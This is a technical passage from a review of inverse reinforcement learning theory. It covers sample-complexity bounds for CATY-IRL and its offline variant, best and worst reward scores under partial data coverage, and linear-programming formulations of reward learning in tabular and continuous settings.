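This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The formula has the same form as the sample complexity of learning the feasible set in a tabular problem, although the latter is measured in single samples from a generative model rather than episodes. Scoring rewards instead of learning the exact set therefore doesn't reduce the data needed for small problems in the worst case. Its advantage is that it can use linear structure, which learning the exact set cannot.

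The proof combines two kinds of difficult problem. In the first, the agent can wait for a while before walking down a tree to one of many leaves, where it picks an action. The action leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per stage until the end, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. In some versions of the problem, a single combination of stage, leaf and action has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state, which raises the best possible return by 2ε. No estimate can be within ε of the best possible return both with and without such a combination, so the learner has to find out whether one exists.

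The good state gives reward for about H stages, so the difference in probability is of order ε/H, and detecting it takes about H²/ε² attempts. There are about SAH combinations of state, action and stage to check, which brings the total to about H³SA/ε² attempts. Requiring a small failure probability δ multiplies this by log(1/δ). This part of the bound applies even to a single known reward.

In the second kind of problem, each leaf can lead to many final states instead of two. A reward named later could make any of these states valuable, so the learner has to estimate how often each action leads to each of them. This accounts for the extra factor of S. The argument only works if the candidates include every bounded reward, so it doesn't show that tabular problems with linear rewards also require S².

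The bound holds even if the learner knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In the difficult problems, the expert goes straight to a separate state and stays there, so its behaviour gives no information about the tree. For the same reason, ignoring the demonstrations during exploration does not hurt CATY-IRL in the worst case. In ordinary problems, the demonstrations might well help, for instance by showing how to reach a part of the environment that random exploration would rarely find.

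A similar construction gives the same lower bound for reward-free exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning. The best previous lower bound had S/H in place of S, which left a factor-of-H gap in the leading term. RF-Express matches the new bound, so the sample complexity of tabular reward-free exploration is now known up to logarithmic factors.

### Whether d² is necessary in linear MDPs

Lazzati and colleagues give no lower bound for linear MDPs. They conjecture that the d² in the number of exploration episodes is unavoidable, because Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy takes at least order d²H²/ε² episodes, even for a single reward that the learner knows from the start. So in linear MDPs, not knowing the reward during exploration doesn't increase the dependence on d, whereas in tabular problems it increases the number of episodes by a factor of S.

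But the proof covers only finding a good policy, which is a different task from estimating its value. In the difficult problems it uses, the learner makes one choice, and the actions are all the vectors φ of length 1. An action succeeds with probability 1/2 + ⟨θ, φ⟩, where every entry of the hidden vector θ is either c or −c for a known number c. The best action points in the same direction as θ, so finding it requires learning most of the signs. However, the best success probability is always 1/2 + c√d, because θ has length c√d whatever its signs are. A learner that knows it faces one of these problems can therefore state the best value without taking any samples.

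Even a learner that doesn't know c can use fewer than order d² samples here. It can try random actions and estimate the squared length of θ by averaging products of pairs of observations, which takes on the order of d^(3/2)/ε² samples.

The conjecture may still be right, because other sets of actions make the value harder to estimate. If the entries of φ can only be 1/√d or −1/√d, the best value depends on the sum of the absolute values of θ's entries. When many of those entries are close to zero, the sum is much harder to estimate than θ's length. A proof for CATY-IRL's task would need difficult problems in which the best values differ, as in the tabular proof.

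The sample complexity of reward-free exploration itself is clearer. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2023) proves a lower bound of order H³d²/ε² and gives an algorithm, LSVI-RFE, that comes within a factor of H of it, at H⁴d²/ε² up to logarithmic factors. LSVI-RFE gives less weight in its regressions to observations where the value of the next state is noisy, and its artificial exploration reward is H times larger than in some earlier methods.

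CATY-IRL should be able to use Hu and colleagues' planner in place of RFLin, because the planner also computes an optimistic value for the initial state and bounds its policy's shortfall by a sum of bonuses. Their paper is about finding policies and doesn't discuss IRL. In the worked example, H⁴d²/ε² is 1.6 × 10⁷, about a tenth of RFLin's first term.

### Which other problems it could handle

Lazzati and colleagues analyse CATY-IRL only for tabular problems, with or without linear rewards, and for linear MDPs. In the 2025 paper they also state two conditions under which it would work for any other class of problem:

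- A reward-free exploration method must be able to estimate J*(r) accurately for all candidate rewards, from a reasonable number of episodes.
- The average over demonstrations must be close to J^E(r) for all candidate rewards, from a number of demonstrations that is at most polynomial in the size parameters of the problem.

Whether the second condition holds depends mostly on the family of rewards. It fails if the states are continuous and any bounded reward is allowed, because the family then includes the reward that is positive only on recorded state-action pairs. It holds for a finite list, and for a family that a finite list can approximate closely, since the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For a family with W adjustable parameters, this logarithm is typically of order W. By this argument, a neural network with a million parameters would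 need billions of demonstrations when H = 10 and ε = 0.5. Such guarantees are of little use for large networks, so it makes more sense to score a trained network as a single reward on fresh demonstrations.

Linear mixture MDPs, in which the transitions are an unknown linear combination of d known models, satisfy the first condition but can fail the second. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) proves that exploration takes at least order d²/ε² episodes and gives a method that matches this rate when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. But the definition of these MDPs doesn't restrict the rewards, so the second condition fails in continuous state spaces unless the user restricts the candidate rewards.

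Computation is a further obstacle. Hu and colleagues compare reward-free methods and list two earlier ones for linear mixture MDPs as computationally inefficient, while all five methods they list for linear MDPs are efficient. Even in linear MDPs, RFLin's running time grows polynomially with the number of actions A, and with infinitely many actions, the dependence on A becomes a factor exponential in d.

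Weakening the linear assumption only slightly can make the first condition fail. In a linear MDP, the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that if only the optimal Q-function is linear, reward-free exploration can take a number of episodes exponential in H. The learner therefore needs to predict the results of the behaviour it uses to explore, as well as having a compact description of the best behaviour.

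It is easier to relax the assumption about rewards. RFLin can plan for a nonlinear reward in an environment with linear transitions if it can look up the reward of any state-action pair at any stage. The expected value of the next state is still linear in the features, so RFLin can estimate it by regression and then add the known reward. However, these estimates can be wrong if the user designs the reward by looking at the exploration data. A reward that is positive only in the recorded next states would distort them, just as the earlier example distorted the average over demonstrations.

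A larger practical question is where the features come from. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) points out that linear MDPs don't specify how to obtain the features, even though they have to condense everything relevant about a state and action into a short vector. In a low-rank MDP, the transitions have the same linear form, but the learner has to find the features as well as the weights.

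Several reward-free exploration algorithms exist for low-rank MDPs, so the first condition can hold there too. But Cheng, Huang and Yang (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity For Reward-free Reinforcement Learning Under Low-rank Mdps*, call the sample complexity of earlier algorithms far from satisfactory. They also prove the first lower bound on sample complexity for reward-free learning in low-rank MDPs, which implies that learning a good policy is strictly harder there than in linear MDPs.

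The second condition is less of a problem. If the learner knows that the right feature map is one of K candidates, covering the linear rewards for all of them adds only a term of order H² log(K)/ε² to the number of demonstrations. A billion candidates would add about 21H²/ε², ignoring constants. Learning the features therefore mainly makes exploration and planning harder, and has much less effect on the number of demonstrations needed.

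### Using it in practice

Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments with CATY-IRL and describe empirical validation as outside the scope of their 2024 paper. Anyone implementing it would have to choose the size of the uncertainty bonus, because the theory fixes it only up to an unspecified constant. With too small a bonus, the planner may underestimate the best return and accept rewards that it should reject, while too large a bonus makes it overestimate that return and reject rewards that fit.

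A simpler test gives a guarantee only when it rejects a reward. The user trains a policy on the candidate reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm, runs that policy, and compares its average return with the expert's. No policy can have an expected return above J*(r), so apart from sampling error, the trained policy's average minus the expert's is at most the true score. If this difference is clearly above the threshold, the user can safely reject the reward, whether or not the environment is linear.

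If the trained policy does no better than the expert, the reward may fit, or training may have failed to find a better policy. To tell which is true, one needs an upper bound on the best return. CATY-IRL's exploration bounds are so large because they guarantee this upper bound for every candidate reward. The simple test also needs further access to the environment for each new candidate, whereas CATY-IRL can score new candidates from the data it already has.

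## When only a fixed dataset is available

CATY-IRL has to explore the environment, and even the simpler test of training a policy on the candidate reward requires access to it. That access is often too dangerous to allow, since a learner that tries unfamiliar manoeuvres may wreck a helicopter or injure someone with a car. Access to the expert can be just as hard to arrange. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the expert's limited availability and the cost of setting up environments as reasons to fix the whole plan for collecting demonstrations in advance. In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed set of recordings.

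Lazzati and colleagues assume two sets of recordings. The first contains the expert's trajectories, which show what the expert earns under a candidate reward. The learner uses the second to estimate the transitions. This second set comes from a behavioural policy, which could be that of other drivers, an older controller or the expert. The behavioural policy covers a combination of state, action and stage if it reaches that combination with probability above zero. Under partial coverage, it never reaches some combinations, so more recordings from the same policy would not show where they lead.

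### An action nobody tried

The score J*(r) − J^E(r) depends on the best return of any policy, including policies that take actions missing from the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues use a two-stage example to show that this makes the score impossible to learn. Every episode starts in state s₀. Action a₁ leads to s₁, while a₂ leads to s₂ with probability q and to s₁ otherwise. The candidate reward is 1 for any action in s₀ or s₂ and 0 for any action in s₁. The expert and the behavioural policy both always take a₁.

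The expert earns 1. If q = 0, no policy can earn more, so the reward scores 0. If q = 1, taking a₂ earns 2, so the reward scores 1. The recordings look the same in both cases, even with infinitely many, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one case. The earlier lower bound for the feasible set grew with the number of states, but this error occurs with only three states, and no number of samples can remove it.

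### Best and worst scores

The recordings still limit what the score can be. Write C(r; p′) for the score that reward r would have if the transitions were p′, and consider every p′ that agrees with the true transitions wherever the behavioural policy goes. Lazzati and colleagues define

C_best(r) = min over p′ of C(r; p′) and C_worst(r) = max over p′ of C(r; p′).

In the example, these are 0 and 1. The true transitions are among the candidates p′, so the true score always lies between the two.

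A reward with a worst score of zero must have a true score of zero, and a reward with a true score of zero must have a best score of zero. Hence

{ r : C_worst(r) = 0 } ⊆ R ⊆ { r : C_best(r) = 0 },

where R is the feasible set. (The 2025 paper prints this with the two outer sets swapped, which contradicts its own definitions.) Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, had already introduced the two outer sets, under the names sub-feasible and super-feasible. They proved that no larger subset of R and no smaller superset of it can be learned from the same recordings.

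Given a threshold Δ, a reward passes if its worst score is at most Δ, fails if its best score is above Δ, and is otherwise undecided. The reward in the example is undecided at Δ = 0.5. The offline paper suggests using its two sets this way to sanity-check rewards from other IRL algorithms, and tries the idea on recorded highway driving.

Best and worst scores can also be computed for an imperfect expert. Suppose we know that the expert in the example falls short by between 0.2 and 0.5. Depending on q, the possible shortfalls run from 0 to 1. The best score is 0 because some value of q puts the shortfall inside the known range. The worst score is 0.5 because q = 1 gives a shortfall of 1, which is 0.5 above the range.

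### CATY-OFF-IRL

CATY-OFF-IRL, the offline version of CATY-IRL, estimates both scores for tabular problems. It estimates the expert's return as before and the transitions from the behavioural data. It then uses extended value iteration to compute the highest and lowest values that J*(r) could take.

The algorithm works backwards from the last stage, like ordinary planning, and uses the estimated transitions for combinations that appear in the data. For any other combination, it assumes that the action leads to the most valuable next state when computing the highest J*(r), and to the least valuable when computing the lowest. In the example, a₂ is worth 1 + 1 = 2 under the first assumption and 1 + 0 = 1 under the second. Subtracting the expert's return of 1 gives the worst and best scores, 1 and 0. The running time is of order HS²A.

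To estimate both scores to within ε for every bounded reward, CATY-OFF-IRL needs a number of behavioural trajectories of order

H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε² d_min),

leaving out smaller logarithms. Here d_min is the probability of the rarest combination that the behavioural policy covers. A further term, of order log(1/δ)/d_min, ensures that every covered combination turns up at least once. For a single reward fixed in advance, H⁵ replaces H⁴ and the factor of S disappears. The number of expert trajectories is the same as for CATY-IRL. This is an advantage over learning the feasible set offline, for which the learner has to see every state the expert visits, however rare.

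In a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 stages, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a behavioural policy that visits all 1,000 state-action pairs equally often at each stage has a d_min of 0.001. The bound is then about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ trajectories, compared with 4 × 10⁸ exploration episodes for CATY-IRL. If the policy visits one of these pairs at a particular stage only once in a million episodes, the bound rises to 1.2 × 10¹³.

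The bound falls again if the behavioural policy never tries that combination at all, because the target changes. Suppose q = 1 in the example and the behavioural policy takes a₂ once in a billion episodes. This counts as covering a₂, so the best and worst scores are both 1. After a million episodes the learner has almost certainly never seen a₂ and still reports a range from 0 to 1. Its best score is off target by 1, but the range contains the true score.

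A combination that appears only once or twice is more dangerous, because CATY-OFF-IRL treats the observed frequencies as exact. If q = 0.5 and the only recorded use of a₂ led to s₁, it reports 0 for both scores, although the true score is 0.5. PIRLO, the main algorithm in the 2024 offline paper, avoids this problem for the feasible set by considering all transition probabilities close to the observed frequencies, allowing larger deviations where there are fewer observations. Once the data include every state that the expert visits, the smaller of PIRLO's two estimated sets contains only feasible rewards with high probability, however rough the transition estimates are. This approach adds a term of order H⁶ to the number of trajectories needed.

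The same precaution would work for scores. If extended value iteration considers all transition probabilities close to the observed frequencies, and the learner allows for sampling error in the expert's return, the reported range contains the true score with high probability for a dataset of any size. With little data the range is wide, so the user can see that the score is uncertain.

Another gap is that the 2025 theorem drops the 2024 paper's assumption that the behavioural policy sometimes takes the expert's actions in every state the expert visits. Without this assumption, the computed best score can be negative. Suppose that q = 1 and the expert takes a₂, earning 2, while the behavioural policy takes only a₁. Extended value iteration then allows a₂ to lead to s₁, which puts the lowest J*(r) at 1 and the best score at 1 − 2 = −1. No policy can beat the optimum, so a negative score is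 meaningless. Estimating the transitions from both datasets together fixes this, and Lazzati and colleagues mention pooling as a practical option, though for a different reason.

### The bitter lesson

In many applications the only recordings are the expert's. If the expert never randomises, the learner sees one action per state and knows nothing about where the others lead. The offline paper calls the consequence "a bitter lesson": any reward with a worst score of zero must satisfy

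r_h(s, a^E) ≥ r_h(s, a)

for every state s that the expert visits at stage h, where a^E is the expert's action and a is any other. The proof is short. An untried action might lead to exactly the same next states as the expert's action. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate reward, so the expert's must be at least as high.

The earlier commuter example shows what this excludes. The motorway is worth 1 and the back road 0.8, even though the back road has the higher immediate reward, 0.7 against 0.1. But someone who has only the commuter's own journeys doesn't know that the back road leads to the town centre. If it led to the ring road, which is worth 0.9, the back road would be worth 1.6, so this reward has a best score of 0 and a worst score of 0.6. The data therefore can't guarantee this reward, even though explanations like it, in which the commuter gives up something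 now for something better later, are what make IRL worth doing.

Some rewards are never ruled out, such as the one that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. Learning such a reward is close to copying the expert and has the same limitations. The inequality also isn't sufficient. In the example with a₁ and a₂, both actions have the same immediate reward in s₀, but the worst score is 1.

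Recordings of other people help the learner. If another driver's journeys show that the back road leads to the town centre, the worst score of the commuter's reward falls from 0.6 to zero. The offline paper proves more generally that if the learner knows where one alternative action leads, and that action's next-state probabilities differ from those of the expert's action, then some guaranteed reward gives the alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

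### What a positive threshold buys

A user with no other recordings can instead accept rewards with a worst score of up to Δ. Lazzati and colleagues point out that for any Δ above zero, some of these rewards favour actions the expert didn't take. But the expert may actually fall short by as much as Δ under an accepted reward.

We can work out how much freedom this gives. Suppose that every untried action leads to the same next states as the expert's. A policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then visits the same states as the expert, equally often, and gains the difference in immediate reward each time. If d_h(s) is the probability that the expert is in state s at stage h, the worst score is therefore at least

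Σ d_h(s) · max_a [r_h(s, a) − r_h(s, a^E)], summed over all states and stages.

So Δ limits the total immediate reward that the expert can appear to give up over an episode. With Δ = 0.1 and 10 stages, the limit averages 0.01 per stage. The commuter gives up 0.6 in one step, so their reward passes only if Δ is at least 0.6.

Such a generous threshold also accepts rewards that explain the behaviour badly. If the reward is changed so that the town centre is also worth 0.9, the back road's true value becomes 1.6 and the commuter falls short by 0.6, but the worst score is still 0.6. The best score does distinguish the two rewards, since it is 0 for the original and 0.6 for the altered one. A user should therefore look at both the best and worst scores.

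### Why this fails in linear MDPs

CATY-OFF-IRL measures coverage separately for each state-action pair. If the behavioural policy covers every pair, the rarest pair has a probability of at most 1/(SA) at each stage, so the bound grows at least as fast as S²A. In a continuous state space, the learner may never see the same pair twice. Lazzati and colleagues therefore leave an offline bound for linear MDPs to future work.

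Counting pairs also ignores information in the features. Suppose a pair is 70% one prototype and 30% another, the next states have values between 0 and 1, and we know from the data that the first prototype leads to an average value of 0.5. If the pair is missing from the data, extended value iteration allows its next value to be anything from 0 to 1. But even if we know nothing about the second prototype, linearity restricts the value to between 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. If the data cover both prototypes, we know the value exactly.

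Offline reinforcement learning already has ways to measure coverage through features. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to its theory, describes three:

- Feature coverage requires the recorded features to span all d dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ measures how well they cover the weakest direction.
- All-policy coverage requires the data to cover wherever any policy might go, which is hard to satisfy.
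- Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only one good policy.

According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), data that span the features are not enough if we know only that every policy's Q-function is linear, whereas single-policy coverage is enough to find a good policy in a linear MDP. More broadly, the tutorial notes that a family of functions can contain the right one without the learner being able to find it.

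The standard method for finding a good policy from fixed data is pessimism. The learner estimates each Q-value in the usual way, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, so it tends to avoid actions that the data covers poorly (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that in linear MDPs, pessimism comes within factors of d and H of the best any method could do with the same dataset, without assuming that the dataset covers everything.

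### What a feature-based score would need

A natural definition takes the best and worst scores over all linear transition models that agree with the data in every feature direction the behavioural policy covers. When the features are blends of prototypes and the data identify some of the prototypes exactly, extended value iteration still works, but it sends each missing prototype, rather than each missing state-action pair, to the most or least valuable state.

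General features are harder to handle because their entries can be negative, so a change in one unknown direction may raise the value of some pairs and lower that of others. Treating the pairs separately ignores this connection, so the resulting range contains the correct one but may be too wide.

With finite data, the learner could reuse RFLin's uncertainty u(φ), adding β · u(φ) to each Q-value for an upper estimate of J*(r) and subtracting it for a lower one. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ at any stage, n trajectories reduce the uncertainty to about 1/√(nλ). Taking β to be of order dH, a rough calculation gives

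n of order d²H⁴/(λε²),

up to logarithms. The weakest feature direction takes the place of the rarest pair, and the number of states drops out. With d = 20, H = 10, ε = 0.5 and the largest possible λ, which is 1/20, this is about 3 × 10⁸ trajectories.

The learner can reject a reward if the data cover just one policy that clearly beats the expert, so good coverage of every direction is unnecessary. A pessimistic algorithm can find such a policy, or a user can propose one and estimate its return from the recordings. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies this estimation problem for linear features. Accepting a reward still requires an upper bound on the best return, and therefore an optimistic estimate. Optimism here only makes the learner less likely to accept a reward, whereas using it to choose actions offline would favour those with the least data.

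In linear mixture MDPs, offline data can be uninformative no matter how varied the behavioural policy is. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) shows that this happens, under the paper's measure of coverage, if the feature map fails a condition called uniform learnability.

These coverage results all concern finding or evaluating policies when the reward is given or observed. In recent work on learning rewards, Kim and colleagues prove their guarantees for finite state spaces and add a penalised neural method for fixed data in larger ones. One of their guarantees uses a different idea of coverage. For every reward under which the optimal policy would fall well short, some demonstrator's behaviour must rule that reward out. This can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but the declared shortfalls must be nearly exact. Softmax methods can also learn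 from fixed data by assuming more about how the expert chooses.

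## Linear programmes with function approximators

CATY-IRL and its offline version can only check candidate rewards, whereas linear programming can also find them. A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear function of unknown numbers, subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers can handle very large ones. Planning in an MDP can be written as a linear programme, which gives a description of the feasible set in which the reward is one of the unknowns.

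### Planning as a linear programme

This description is simplest with an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ. We multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that a policy's occupancy measure d(s, a) adds up to 1 and its return is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a). Let μ₀(s) be the probability that an episode starts in s. A table of non-negative numbers d(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

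Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side adds the share due to starting in s and the share due to transitions into s. Planning is a linear programme that finds the d with the highest return among those that satisfy these equations.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme that bounds the first. Here the dual has one unknown v(s) per state, and it minimises (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) subject to the Bellman inequalities

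v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a.

Write ℓ(s, a) for the slack, which is the left side minus the right. If we multiply each occupancy equation by v(s), add them up and rearrange, we get

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) ℓ(s, a).

The slack is never negative, so any v that satisfies the inequalities gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. The lowest such bound equals J*(r), and the optimal state values attain it. The left side of the last equation is the duality gap. The expert is optimal under r exactly when some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and makes the expert's duality gap zero, which means the slack is zero at every state-action pair the expert visits. Allowing a gap of up to Δ gives the larger set R_Δ.

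The same argument works for a finite horizon without discounting, with separate values for each stage. In the commuter example, the values are 1 at home, 0.9 on the ring road and 0.1 in the town centre. The slack is 1 − (0.1 + 0.9) = 0 for the motorway and 1 − (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.2 for the back road, so the commuter's choice of the motorway is optimal. If the value in the centre is 0.9 instead, the back road's inequality requires the value at home to be at least 1.6. The motorway's slack is then at least 0.6, which is how far the commuter falls short of the optimum.

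Both r and v appear linearly in all these conditions, so a solver can look for a reward and the proof that it fits at the same time, without planning separately for each candidate. In a large problem, we can write r and v as weighted sums of a few features and solve for the weights. Choosing poor features for v is fairly safe, because any v that satisfies the inequalities is still a valid upper bound. If the bound is too high, the programme may miss rewards that fit, but it won't accept rewards that don't. The features for v need care even in a linear MDP, where the optimal Q-function is linear in φ(s, a) but the state values are maxima over actions and generally aren't linear in any simple features.

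Features reduce the number of unknowns but not the number of inequalities. There is still one inequality for every state and action, so a continuous problem has infinitely many.

### One continuous variable and a few actions

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) dealt with the infinitely many inequalities by checking them on a grid of states. In their basic setting, the state is a number between −1 and 1, there are finitely many actions, and the reward depends only on the state. The learner knows the expert's policy, which is to take action a₁ in every state.

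The method expands the transition probabilities in a series of basis functions, such as sines and cosines, keeps k × k coefficients for each action, and estimates them from random transitions. A linear programme then chooses the coefficients of the reward. It requires a₁ to beat every other action by at least 1 at every grid point, which rules out constant rewards. Among the remaining rewards, it picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. If everything changes smoothly enough, a₁ is also the best action between the grid points.

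The number of samples is of order k² log(k/δ), times a factor that grows when no reward clearly separates a₁ from the alternatives. With k = 25 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 5 million samples to keep the sampling error in one action's coefficients below 0.1. Fewer were enough in tests on randomly generated problems.

The theorem requires the absolute values in each row of the coefficient matrix to add up to less than 1/(2γ). Because next-state probabilities integrate to 1, one row has a sum of exactly 1 in an orthonormal basis that includes a constant function. With such a basis, the theorem applies only when γ is below 1/2, so a reward two steps away counts for less than a quarter of an immediate one. The main test of the whole algorithm used γ = 0.7, and the failure rate still fell with n/k² as predicted, where n is the number of samples. The algorithm therefore seems to work in cases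 the proof doesn't cover.

The grid and the number of basis functions grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dexter and colleagues avoid this only when the state splits into small blocks that evolve independently. The learner can then solve each block separately and add up the rewards.

### Replacing infinitely many constraints with random ones

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) allows continuous actions too, and experts whose policies may be random or depend on the past. It assumes that the states and actions form bounded, closed sets and that the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes the expected value of any smooth function of the next state by at most a proportional amount. Many systems with Gaussian noise satisfy this.

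They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and with ordinary discounted totals, without the factor 1 − γ. For a cost c and a value function u, the slack is

ℓ(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[u(x′)] − u(x),

where x is the state and x′ is the next one. A cost is ε-feasible if some Lipschitz u keeps the slack above −ε everywhere and keeps the expert's total discounted slack below ε. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the expert is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the lowest possible cost. Their sets are therefore the sets R_Δ in different units. At γ = 0.99 the conversion factor is 101, so an ε that looks small can allow a large shortfall.

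To exclude constant costs, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the slack to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. Under a constant cost, an exact solution has zero slack at every state the agent can reach, so it fails this requirement if the agent can reach every state.

The exclusion weakens when ε is positive. If c is zero and u is a slightly negative constant, there is a little slack everywhere, and the total can reach 1. In the paper's test problem, zero cost is no longer excluded once ε reaches 0.25. The programme minimises ε, so a result near 0.25 on this problem would mean that it had found nothing better than zero cost.

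The variables of the full programme are n_c weights for the cost features, n_u weights for the value features, and ε. It minimises ε subject to the conditions above and a limit θ on the total size of each set of weights. If the features can represent the true cost and its value function exactly, the smallest ε is zero. Otherwise, it is at most a constant times the sum of the two approximation errors, which include errors in the functions' slopes as well as in the functions themselves. The constant exceeds 100,000 at γ = 0.99, so the bound mainly shows that better features help. In practice, a large ε is a sign that the features are inadequate.

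The infinitely many slack conditions remain. Kamoutsi and colleagues handle them with the scenario approach, a method from control theory. They draw N state-action pairs at random and impose the condition only at those. A general theorem for convex programmes guarantees that the solution then violates the condition on only a small fraction of all pairs, provided that N is large compared with the number of unknowns divided by that fraction. The theorem does not bound the size of the violations, but the slack is Lipschitz, so if it is more than ϵ too low at one point, it is also too low in a ball around that point, with a radius of about ϵ/L for some constant L. If the fraction is smaller than the probability of a sample landing in such a ball, no violation that large can exist.

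This gives a sample size of order

N ≈ (n_c + n_u + log(1/δ)) · (L/ϵ)^D,

up to constants and logarithms, where D is the number of state and action variables together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting cost is feasible to within ϵ of the ε that the programme reports.

The exponent D makes N grow quickly as ϵ shrinks. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle, a speed and a torque for each joint, so D = 21, and halving ϵ multiplies N by about 2 million. Kamoutsi and colleagues call the method attractive for small to medium-sized problems and suggest that sampling where the expert goes might scale better. It might, but the inequalities are meant to rule out policies that beat the expert, and those policies may well go elsewhere.

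When the learner has only demonstrations and a simulator, it also needs on the order of

θ² n_c log(n_c/δ)/((1 − γ)²ϵ²)

expert trajectories, ignoring the size of the features, and it has to simulate several next states for each of the N pairs. The number of trajectories doesn't depend on D, so, as with CATY-IRL, the expensive part is bounding what anyone else could earn. The bounds for linear MDPs avoid exponential growth because they assume transitions of low rank, which is a far stronger assumption than smoothness.

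The numerical test is small. The state follows x′ = −1.5x + a plus noise, states and actions lie between −10 and 10, the true cost is x² + a², and γ = 0.99. There are three value features (1, x and x²) and nine cost features, which include both terms of the true cost. Over 1,000 runs, the learned cost became more likely to be feasible as N grew, and far fewer samples were enough than the theorem requires. When the transition law was unknown, the method needed many more sampled pairs for the same reliability. In the paper's text, the success rate rises as the tolerance ϵ shrinks, but this must be a slip, since any cost that passes at one tolerance also passes at a larger one. The test shows the effect of sampling, but it doesn't cover poor features or high dimensions, because the features contained the right answer and D was only 2.

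More recent work in control theory uses the same linear reformulation. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) applies it to systems whose state and action spaces are boxes. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) extends it to noisy observations of the expert.

### Using only the expert's recordings

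Without a simulator, the learner has to estimate the constraints from the demonstrations. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024), Kim, Zhang and colleagues do this for problems with finitely many states. They weight each Bellman inequality by how often the expert visits that state-action pair, loosen the occupancy equations to allow for sampling error, and permit a small duality gap. The rewards that satisfy the resulting constraints form a polytope. An earlier offline method penalised rarely visited pairs in a way that made the set of rewards non-convex and so harder to search.

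The paper's main theorem compares the expert with every policy whose occupancy measure is at most B times the expert's. With N trajectories, the expert falls short of these policies by at most order B√(SA/N), plus terms for the permitted gap and for truncating trajectories. If the expert leaves some actions untried, no finite B covers all policies, contrary to the paper's claim that a large enough B does. The guarantee then covers only policies that stay within what the expert has demonstrated, which is the familiar problem of partial coverage. For example, if there is one state with two actions and the expert always takes a₁, the method gives a₂ a reward of 0 because it assigns zero to unseen state-action pairs. With enough data, a reward of −1 for a₁ then satisfies every constraint, even though the expert does as badly as possible under this reward.

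The paper's method avoids this particular failure in practice by choosing the reward in the polytope that maximises the expert's lead over a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. In the example, this gives a₁ a reward of 1. The framework can also include people's comparisons between pairs of trajectories, because a judgement that one trajectory earns at least as much as another is also a linear inequality.

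Kim and colleagues tested the method on random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, where the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. Over 200 runs at each sample size, they measured how far the optimal behaviour under the learned reward was from the true optimum. The linear programme generally did better than a maximum likelihood method that assumes a softmax expert. Reducing the permitted gap improved the results, and so did adding comparisons, especially when people rated how much better one trajectory was. In a separate test with comparisons only, the error of the linear programme also fell faster than that of a likelihood method. However, the simulated people in that test always preferred the better trajectory, which fits the linear constraints but not the likelihood method's assumption that choices are noisy.

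The paper notes that the programme stays linear if the unknowns are linear functions of a smaller set of parameters. It leaves neural networks to future work.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

That future work arrived with the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues on imperfect demonstrators. In their linear programme, demonstrator k, with occupancy measure d_k and a declared limit ε_k on its shortfall, adds one inequality:

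(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − Σ d_k(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ε_k.

The same v works for every demonstrator, because the best possible return under r doesn't depend on who is demonstrating. With K demonstrators, the programme has K of these inequalities, plus the Bellman inequalities and the constraint that rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards, and it shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's declared limit is lower than its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set.

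The aim is to recover the rewards that fit an unobserved optimal expert. Two theorems bound how suboptimal this expert could be under any reward that remains in the set.

The first applies when the demonstrators are nearly optimal. Take any weighted average of the demonstrators, with occupancy measure d and average declared limit ε. If d* is the optimal expert's occupancy measure, the optimal expert's shortfall is at most

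Σ |d(s, a) − d*(s, a)| + ε.

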